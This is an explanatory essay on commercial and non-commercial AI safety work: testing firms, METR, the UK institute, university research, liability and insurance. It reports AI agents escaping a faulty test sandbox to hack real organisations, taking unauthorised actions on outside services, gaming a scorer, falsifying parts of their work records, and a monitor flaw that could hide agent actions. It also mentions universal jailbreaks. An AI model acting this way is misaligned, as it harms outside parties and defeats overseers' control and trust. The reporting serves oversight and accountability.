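Irregular says the fault was hard to notice. Its tests are full of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour constantly raises alarms. The break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The six runs that Anthropic found were about one in 23,500. If a monitor wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the harmless runs, staff would have to search through about 1,400 false alarms to find those six.

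That explains why Irregular didn't notice the attacks, but not why it missed the open connection. Checking whether a supposedly isolated computer can reach the internet doesn't require judging the model's behaviour. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed "like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". Anthropic accepts that it should have caught the fault too. It had made the same mistake about internet access, and had mostly checked only a sample of test records afterwards.

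Irregular also says that its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents happened in a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's August post omitted the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident, and that outsiders could not check any of the post's claims.

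In November, Lahav gave a plainer explanation, blaming human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls set up incorrectly, and that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. If so, a simple check in the spring could have prevented all of these break-ins. Irregular's customers want results before a launch, so competition between developers may put their testers under time pressure and make them less careful too.

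The UK AI Security Institute, a public tester, also had an accident that summer. It deliberately gave models internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it, and they took unauthorised actions on outside services. OpenAI says the institute detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. The institute's published report named the models and counted the incidents, which Irregular's did not. One accident each is too little evidence to compare commercial and public testing, but other testers can learn more from the institute's report.

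### What changed

Irregular disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs and notified the organisations affected. It promised more manual review of what models do, repeated checks that fictional names have not become real ones, and a white paper on safe testing. According to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. Doing so makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

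Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers must by default keep models offline and confirm this before each evaluation. A monitor must follow each run live and stop it if the model goes outside the agreed limits. Testers should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because a model told there is none may treat a real website as part of the simulation. They should also check that every task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as Claude did. This check rules out the impossible tasks that Frenkel describes.

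Google also worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, and OpenAI began to review how it handles outside tests. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. One is to assume that agents will often find and exploit faulty settings, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices would have applied to Irregular's error, but testers who are short of time can skip them.

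Irregular does not seem to have lost business over this. Nevo says in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that the company lost no clients, its relationships with them grew stronger and more people applied to work there. He has an interest in saying so, and the customers may have had good reasons to stay, since the fault was easy to fix and they shared some of the blame. But the organisations that the models hacked were not Irregular's customers, so they had no contracts to cancel.

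### The missing measurements

Irregular's growth and the prices paid for Protect AI and Lakera are good evidence that businesses want these services. Showing that the services make AI safer would require comparing outcomes with and without them. A large deployer could do this at little cost by switching on an agent monitor for a randomly chosen half of its teams and counting harmful actions in both halves after six months. It would have to count them the same way in both halves, because the monitor also reveals harmful actions that would otherwise go unnoticed. The seller could then publish the difference along with the number of false alarms.

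Testing firms need to be measured differently, because a test protects people only if it finds a fault and the developer acts on it. A useful record would list the faults each firm found, the faults it missed that appeared after release, and what the developer changed. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 would be one entry. Developers could also plant known faults in a model and see which firms find them, as Anthropic did with its own teams in the hidden-aim experiment.

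Testers should also report how often their own tests go wrong, which requires a record of how they set up each run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers insist on this record, so that a tester who discovers a fault months later can tell them which runs it affected. Without it, a developer may not learn that it released a model based on a faulty test.

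Even good measurements of today's products would leave open Hobbhahn's question of whether those products will work on far more capable systems. Sellers could start to answer it by testing an unchanged monitor on each new generation of models and publishing how much its detection rate falls.

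## Safety work done without a market

The strong claim that markets are the only source of AI safety is fairly easy to test, because many people work on safety without selling anything. Charities, governments and universities have measured what AI systems can do, investigated accidents and invented methods that developers now use. If some of this work made AI safer, the strong claim is false.

### METR's measurements

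Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for AI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The group she founded became METR, which is funded mainly by donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models.

METR's best-known research measures how long a task an AI agent can finish by itself. Its researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results:

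chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon. The number *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, *h* was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the model reached 80 percent success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. Those figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, at which the model would reach 95 percent success only on tasks of about two minutes. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can safely work unsupervised for five hours.

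The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR has since found faster growth from 2024 onwards. By May 2026, its tasks were too easy for the best models, and it considered results above 16 hours unreliable.

Forecasters rely heavily on this work, and Anthropic cites it when describing how fast AI is improving. So far it has probably changed people's expectations of AI more than their actions. METR had a more direct effect by devising an earlier way for developers to tie their safeguards to the measured abilities of their models. Many developers have since adopted policies based on it, so the frontier safety frameworks that spread among companies began partly in a charity.

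Each developer could measure task lengths for its own models. But a measurement covering every developer's models is a public good, and few people would trust a ranking made by one of the companies being ranked. METR has also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which none of the four would have shown to a rival. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without any human knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

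Companies that sell AI tools have little reason to look for results that would hurt sales. One such result came from a 2025 trial in which METR allowed 16 experienced programmers to use AI tools on a random selection of their tasks. The tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools, though the programmers thought the tools had made them faster, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). The finding describes the tools of early 2025 and may well be out of date.

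### Investigations inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the natural buyer for an investigation was OpenAI, the company an investigator might criticise. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI without payment, using about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings from about 1,300 records of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

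Many of the agents had been given targets that couldn't be broken into by the intended route, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are like this. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could already have fooled the scorer when they attacked a company mainly to learn how to do so. They also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records, which matters to any developer that relies on such records to find out what its agents did.

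The visit also improved the evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 records, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search. OpenAI also used the researchers' findings in its report on the attack.

A separate review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents had more practical results. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but they have not verified this.

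### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, well before accidents made companies worry about their AI agents. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent US agency.

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure (such as letting the model use tools on an isolated computer) and a way of scoring the results. Inspect then runs the same test on models from different companies and records each step, so others can repeat the test or check it for mistakes. METR, which had built its own testing software, began moving its task-length measurements to Inspect in January 2026.

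Markets can supply testing tools of this kind, and OpenAI released one in 2023. But a company has little reason to maintain them for its rivals, and a government would hesitate to depend on software designed by a company it was testing.

The institute also attacks models' safeguards, often before release. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The safeguards were improving, however. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

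Developers have changed their products in response. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses since May, and that it had fixed problems as a result. Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't tell how much harm the changes prevented. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model will behave in other settings.

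Few customers were asking for protection against an AI-assisted biological attack, because no such attack had happened and most of the victims would be strangers to them. Developers now pay Gray Swan to attack their safeguards, so this work has a market, but the institute helped pay for the company's largest contest.

### Results from universities

In 2021, researchers at New York University published BBQ, a test of social bias with more than 58,000 questions. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it's unknown. A second version includes the answer, to test whether the model follows a stereotype despite the evidence. The models tested by the NYU researchers often relied on stereotypes when the answer was missing.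 Anthropic and OpenAI have since used BBQ on new models and published the scores. A developer selling to employers had little reason to invent a test that was likely to embarrass it, especially as the people harmed by a biased model are often not its customers.

In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that many jailbreaks worked much less well than their inventors had claimed. Earlier tests often counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse, even when its answer was useless. The Berkeley test, StrongREJECT, also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. OpenAI used it to test its o1 model. People would have been less inclined to believe the finding about jailbreaks if it had come from AI developers, who would have welcomed it.

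The university method with the widest use also saves developers money. Training on human feedback normally relies on a second model to score the main model's answers. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to do without the second model. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B. Let *r*ᴬ be the probability that the model gives answer A now, divided by the probability before this training began, and let *r*ᴮ be the same ratio for B. The method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to raise

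(*r*ᴬ)^*β* / ((*r*ᴬ)^*β* + (*r*ᴮ)^*β*)

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. If *β* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the value is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8.

Meta used the method to train Llama 3 in 2024, partly on examples meant to make the model safer. A company that discovered it first might have kept it secret, since it makes training simpler and cheaper for anyone who uses it. But the method can teach a model to flatter as easily as to refuse a dangerous request, because it trains the model on whatever preferences the developer chooses.

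### The defence of the strong claim

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that all of this work depended on the market. METR, the institute and the universities were testing or improving models that companies had built to make money. Without those models, these groups would have had much less to study.

They also need the companies' permission for much of what they do. OpenAI could redact METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators again. These concerns affected how it drafted and redacted the account, though it stands by its conclusions.

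Anthropic redacted far more in November 2026, when METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote, "We redacted a lot." He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real safety concern, but outsiders can't judge how much of the redaction it justifies.

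Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in universities rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. Governments also accept help from companies. Britain is spending £165 million on a programme against biological threats, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

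Much of the charitable money comes from technology fortunes as well. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which a former Google chief executive co-founded, and Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design software company Figma. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, mainly gives away money that Dustin Moskovitz made at Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

When FTX collapsed in 2022, its fund stopped paying grants it had promised, and the bankrupt company's lawyers reclaimed some it had already paid. The Alignment Research Center, to which METR then belonged, said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Anthropic kept the roughly $500 million it had received from FTX because it had given shares in exchange, which the bankrupt company later sold at a large profit. Creditors can reclaim a gift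 from a charity much more easily than an investment from a company, so the nonprofits were more exposed to FTX's failure than Anthropic was.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring in far more. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and that pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day of trading, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That increased the pledge's value on paper by about $19 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

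Much of this money will go to causes such as global health, and many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring. But if a safety charity came to rely on this money, its income would depend on Anthropic's share price, which a long pause in AI development would probably reduce.

### Weaknesses of charities and governments

Donors can distort safety work, as customers do, and there are fewer of them. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. When Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind, he asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his research expenses. NDTV Profit reports that Coefficient Giving encouraged him to propose something more ambitious, which became Sampura Research. Jain benefited, but a researcher whose ideas don't appeal to the main funder has few other places to apply.

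Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons, but donors whose wealth depends on AI companies would have an obvious motive not to fund campaigns to stop those companies. Transformer, which reported her complaint, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about political groups in particular. He thinks a handful of organisations with similar tactics would receive most of the new money, leaving politicians who favour other approaches to AI safety without support.

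METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which protects its independence but cuts it off from many of the people most likely to give. More money wouldn't solve all its problems. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who could otherwise work at frontier developers, so it must compete with those companies for staff.

Governments also struggle to compete with companies for researchers, and they usually hire more slowly. The US federal government takes about 100 days on average to fill a job. The British institute has attracted researchers from leading developers partly by paying well above normal civil service rates, though companies can still pay far more.

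Public bodies also depend on whoever is in office. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. The US institute lost "safety" from its name that June, and Hatheway cites industry sources who said the administration had sidelined it. Public funding can grow quickly when politicians are worried. Britain announced £120 million more for its institute in October 2026, two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

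### What remains of "only"

The defence shows that companies supplied the models and much of the money, but donors and governments, not customers, chose the safety work, often because nobody was selling it. If safety counts as a product of markets whenever somebody once earned the money in business, then so does almost everything that charities and governments pay for, and the strong claim gives no guidance on how to make AI safer. In its ordinary sense the claim is false, because METR and the British institute found weaknesses that no customer had paid them to find and that developers say they have fixed.

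Dependence on access is a better argument, but companies control access because the law lets them. METR has to ask for the kind of evidence that crash investigators can demand from an airline. To investigate an accident thoroughly, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legal right to do these things would make outside investigators much less dependent on a company's goodwill.

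The evidence fits the moderate claim better. Stanford's training method and New York University's bias test were free, and leading developers used both. The training method made their work cheaper, so they had a reason to build it into their products. The bias test gave them scores to publish, but much less reason to spend money on improving those scores.

Markets can also help once somebody has found a fault. OpenAI had the engineers and the commercial incentive to repair its monitoring system, because businesses won't want agents that can hide what they are doing. Despite that incentive, two visiting researchers found weaknesses that OpenAI had not.

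## Liability and insurance

Customers gave OpenAI a reason to repair its monitoring system. Courts can give companies another reason to fix problems by making them pay people who were never their customers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. EconoFact calls this the largest copyright settlement in history.

A successful lawsuit raises *s*, the share of a harm that the developer bears. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, *s* would be 1, and developers would save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Insurance replaces this uncertain liability with a yearly premium and gives the insurer, which would have to pay the claims, a reason to ask for precautions.

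### What a victim has to prove

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. This makes it hard to sue a developer that is about as careful as its rivals, even if the whole industry is careless.

Strict liability removes that defence. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for any resulting injuries, however careful they were. An essay in Noema gives these examples and argues that courts should treat building powerful AI systems that nobody understands the same way. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. A developer whose model helps hospitals find diseases collects only a small part of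 that benefit. If it had to pay for every harm, it might withdraw a model that does more good than damage.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries about innovation more generally. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that American law limited liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. But these limits often came with conditions. For example, a company that launches rockets from the United States needs a federal licence and has to buy liability insurance, and these requirements partly replace the threat of lawsuits.

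### Damage larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes Ball's example of someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so a court could bankrupt the company and still leave most of the damage unpaid.

Suppose such an attack has a 1 percent chance each year, and a precaution costing $10 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of $25 billion of damage a year, so society gains from it. But Anthropic can lose only $800 billion, so the precaution saves its owners an average of $4 billion a year and they turn it down. However well the courts work, *s* can't rise above 0.16 in this example.

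Baker adds that the first precautions usually do the most good. In his model, the $5 trillion event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the company has only 8 percent of the incentive it should have, because losses beyond $400 billion make no difference once it is bankrupt. It still spends $13.3 million on safety, which removes 78 percent of the risk. Society would want it to spend $35.2 million, which would remove 98 percent. These figures depend on Baker's assumption about how quickly the benefits of extra spending decline, but they show that a company with far too little incentive may still prevent most of a risk.

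Smaller disasters would bankrupt some developers but not others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Cristian Trout finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a bill of $20 billion, which he considers the most that any company could insure, while several startups probably could not. He was surprised to conclude that the race for market share and the neglect of shared safety research were bigger problems for the industry than judgment-proofness.

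Trout wrote when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. At Ball's later figure, it could probably also pay $20 billion. Lawfare cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company worth $800 billion might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but no more than a twentieth of the cost of the pandemic.

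### Punitive damages for near misses

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because afterwards nobody could sue or collect damages. He wants courts to collect some of those damages before a disaster happens, in cases where an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. The victim would win ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that the developer risked.

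To give the developer the full incentive, the punitive damages in each such case would have to be

(yearly chance of the disaster × harm that nobody could collect) / yearly chance of a smaller accident

In Ball's example, nobody could collect damages for $4.2 trillion of the harm from a disaster. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, that uncollectible harm averages $42 billion a year. Under Weil's remedy, the developer would make up this amount through punitive damages for smaller accidents that lead to a lawsuit. If such accidents have a 20 percent chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be $210 billion per accident. If the chance is only 5 percent, they would have to be $840 billion, which is more than the company is worth. The remedy therefore restores the full incentive only if these smaller accidents are several times as common as disasters.

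Courts would also struggle to estimate these chances. Experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at well under 1 percent to more than half, and a judge or jury would have to choose a figure with billions of dollars at stake. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful, though it lets courts consider likely harm as well as actual harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* says the proposal could make even small incidents "existentially costly" for large AI companies. The scheme is meant to have this effect, but courts might refuse to apply it for that reason.

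A developer facing such sums might also suppress the warnings without removing the danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have blocked its agents from reaching that one company, which would have prevented a repeat of the small accident but done nothing to prevent a larger one. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest further precaution against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Sealing off the test network properly would meet that condition. But his rule doesn't stop a developer from hiding an accident or paying the victim to keep quiet.

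Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different proposal, in which all frontier developers share whatever damages the responsible company can't pay. This would give them a reason to watch each other. Five developers worth $800 billion each could together cover most of a $5 trillion loss. However, the scheme wouldn't make the most reckless developer itself more careful, because that developer already stands to lose everything, so it works only if rivals can see what that developer is doing and make it stop.

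American nuclear plant operators have shared large losses in a similar way since 1975. According to Trout, they set up an effective body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### How an insurer could make AI safer

An insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect customers' work, refuse coverage until a customer adopts a precaution, and make customers pay the first part of any loss. Insurers also sometimes pay for safety research. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied the government to require airbags.

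But insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose an accident would cost a company $20 million, and a precaution costing $100,000 a year lowers its yearly chance by one percentage point. The precaution saves the company an average of $200,000 a year, so it pays for itself. If the company then buys insurance that leaves it to pay only the first $2 million of a loss, the precaution saves it just $20,000 a year, so the company stops taking it. An insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $180,000 for customers who take the precaution, but only if it can check that they have.

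Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest developers are the most likely to buy insurance. If careful developers lose an average of $10 million a year to accidents and careless ones lose $30 million, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $20 million. That gives careful developers little reason to buy, so the insurer is left with the careless ones and has to charge $30 million. A law requiring everyone to buy insurance keeps the careful developers in, but they then pay for the others' carelessness unless the insurer learns to distinguish them.

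Evidence from car insurance suggests that monitoring makes a large difference to safety. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths in the United States. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman later studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer while monitored.

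The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to apply insurance, standards and audits to AI. In their 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*, its co-founder Rune Kvist and his colleagues call this combination an "incentive flywheel". An insurer that pays for accidents wants a standard that prevents them. Auditors check whether a company meets the standard, and the result affects its premium. The insurer learns from each accident that still happens where the standard is weak, and improves both the standard and the next round of audits.

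The people proposing the flywheel have an obvious commercial interest, because their company sells a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents. The flywheel also works only if whoever writes the standard loses money when it is too weak. Startups that design insurance policies often pass most of the risk to larger insurers and earn a commission, which gives them a reason to sell more policies even if the standard is poor. Insurers also learn slowly from claims, while developers replace their models every few months, so some of the lessons will be about systems no longer in use.

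### Trout's conditions

Trout also works for AIUC, though it did not fund his research. He is more cautious than the essay, and argues that insurance reduces harm when two conditions hold. First, something must already be making companies less careful than they should be, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. Second, the insurer's efforts must prevent more harm than its coverage encourages.

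Trout expects little benefit for accidents that hurt customers, because customers already punish companies for those. He expects more for rare catastrophes that mostly harm outsiders. He thinks developers are least prepared for these, because founders tend to be overconfident and the company that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Whether insurers take this opportunity depends on the customers, the risk, the insurers and the law. Insurers make more effort with a few large customers than with thousands of small ones, because inspecting each customer costs money. They also make more effort when a single accident could ruin the insurer. If their losses will be small, they tend to sell limited policies and use the claims they receive to work out the right price.

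Specialist insurers usually prevent more losses than general ones, and mutual insurers, which belong to their customers, have the best record. A mutual's owners keep the savings when there are fewer accidents. If an ordinary insurer pays for safety research, a competitor may use the results to undercut it.

The law matters because an insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. Strict liability leaves less room for this, since the company has to pay whether or not it was careless. Insurers struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, and with harms nobody has yet imagined. Trout notes that insurers failed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid pandemic, though he adds that governments did no better.

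### Fire, boilers and fuel tanks

The AIUC essay starts its history with Benjamin Franklin, who helped found a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752. The company inspected houses and charged more for dangerous ones. It later refused to cover houses with trees in front, because the trees obstructed firefighters. In 1784, some of the owners founded a rival insurer that accepted trees for an extra charge. Competition thus let people keep a hazard if they paid extra, although a fire could still spread to their neighbours.

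Factory owners made more use of mutual insurance. Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, made his mill safer from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so in 1835 he and other mill owners formed a mutual that would accept only well-protected factories. The better modern evidence comes from Switzerland, where some cantons give a public insurer a monopoly on building insurance. Gebhard Kirchgässner's research suggests that a monopoly insurer invests more in preventing losses. That supports Trout's point about competition, but a public monopoly is weak evidence of what markets can do.

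Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers as a condition of insuring them. It is hard to tell how many explosions this prevented, because the owner of a worn-out boiler could go without insurance. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state made boiler safety rules compulsory. American states now commonly let insurers' engineers do the inspections the law requires, so regulation gave private inspectors a wider role.

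Underground fuel tanks provide a much clearer test. When tanks leaked, many American states paid for the cleanup from a public fund that charged every owner about the same. Michigan closed its fund to new leaks in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with states that kept their funds and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. This is good evidence for the moderate claim. But federal law required owners to show that they could pay for a leak, so most could not avoid the higher premiums by going uninsured.

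Judson Boomhower studied a similar requirement for Texas oil and gas producers, who could previously escape cleanup costs by going bankrupt. Once they had to provide a financial guarantee, small producers' environmental records improved substantially. Some small producers cut production, and larger companies with better records took over most of what they gave up. The same rule for AI might push out small developers, which would help safety only if the large ones were more careful.

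Compulsory insurance doesn't always help. Trout cites research suggesting that insurance against routine pollution made some Chinese companies less careful. He finds better results for large accidents, such as oil spills, than for small, frequent ones.

### Nuclear power and cyberattacks

Nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for insuring catastrophes from a new technology. Private insurers at first refused to cover reactors, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money above what insurers would pay. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, now employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings.

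No American reactor accident has caused a large loss of life, but insurers don't deserve most of the credit, because federal regulators also license and inspect the plants and the operators monitor each other. The judgment-proof problem also remains partly unsolved. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators would contribute enough to bring the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

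Cyber insurance covers technology closer to AI, and its record is worse. Insurers have made some basic precautions more common, such as requiring employees to confirm a login with a second device, by refusing to cover companies without them. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers have had trouble judging how secure a particular company is. They also found that after an attack, insurers hire lawyers who help customers avoid blame by keeping damaging findings secret. Other companies then can't learn from the attack, and the insurer learns less about how to prevent the next one.

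Cyber insurers' experience may not transfer to AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber precautions did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has something to gain from this claim, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, but a password check would not have stopped a company's own AI agent from misusing the access it had been given.

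### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI much safer, but only if governments intervene. He would require only the few leading developers to buy it, and only for named catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude, such as attacks on power grids. Each policy would cover a minimum of about $2 billion. Developers could not use a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent company), because a captive has no more reason to be strict than its owner does.

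He opposes a broader rule that would make thousands of businesses buy smaller policies for all kinds of AI accidents. He argues that insurers would give each business little attention and wait for claims, and that the largest developers would insure themselves.

Trout says insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit. He expects nobody to offer a policy above about $500 million. Under his plan, governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they refused, force insurance companies to cover them jointly. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Trout thinks the leading developers could afford.

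The premium would do little to correct the incentives in Ball's example, because an insurer that can lose only $2 billion has no reason to charge for the other $4,998 billion of damage. Trout himself doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies each had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, a $200 million premium won't change their behaviour either, and compulsory insurance has to work through inspections, shared research and the insurer's power to refuse cover. A refusal would stop a developer from operating legally, so the insurer would have much the same power as a licensing agency.

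A mutual owned by the developers might hesitate to use that power against its own members. It would have better access to technical expertise than any outside insurer, and its members would lose money if one of them caused a disaster. But they would also all want rules that let them keep releasing models. Trout concedes that under negligence law a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because courts judge its customers by those standards, so his proposal is much more convincing under strict liability.

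Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and where people use its models, would discourage the company from expanding too fast. That would be a benefit, but a developer would not pay a lower premium for making a given model safer.

### What insurers sold in 2026

Few companies had bought AI-specific insurance, but many had some protection under general policies that did not mention AI. Insurers spent 2026 removing that protection. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard terms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports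 that many leading insurers have applied to use these exclusions. It adds that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI by anyone, though courts may interpret such broad wording in the customer's favour if it is ambiguous.

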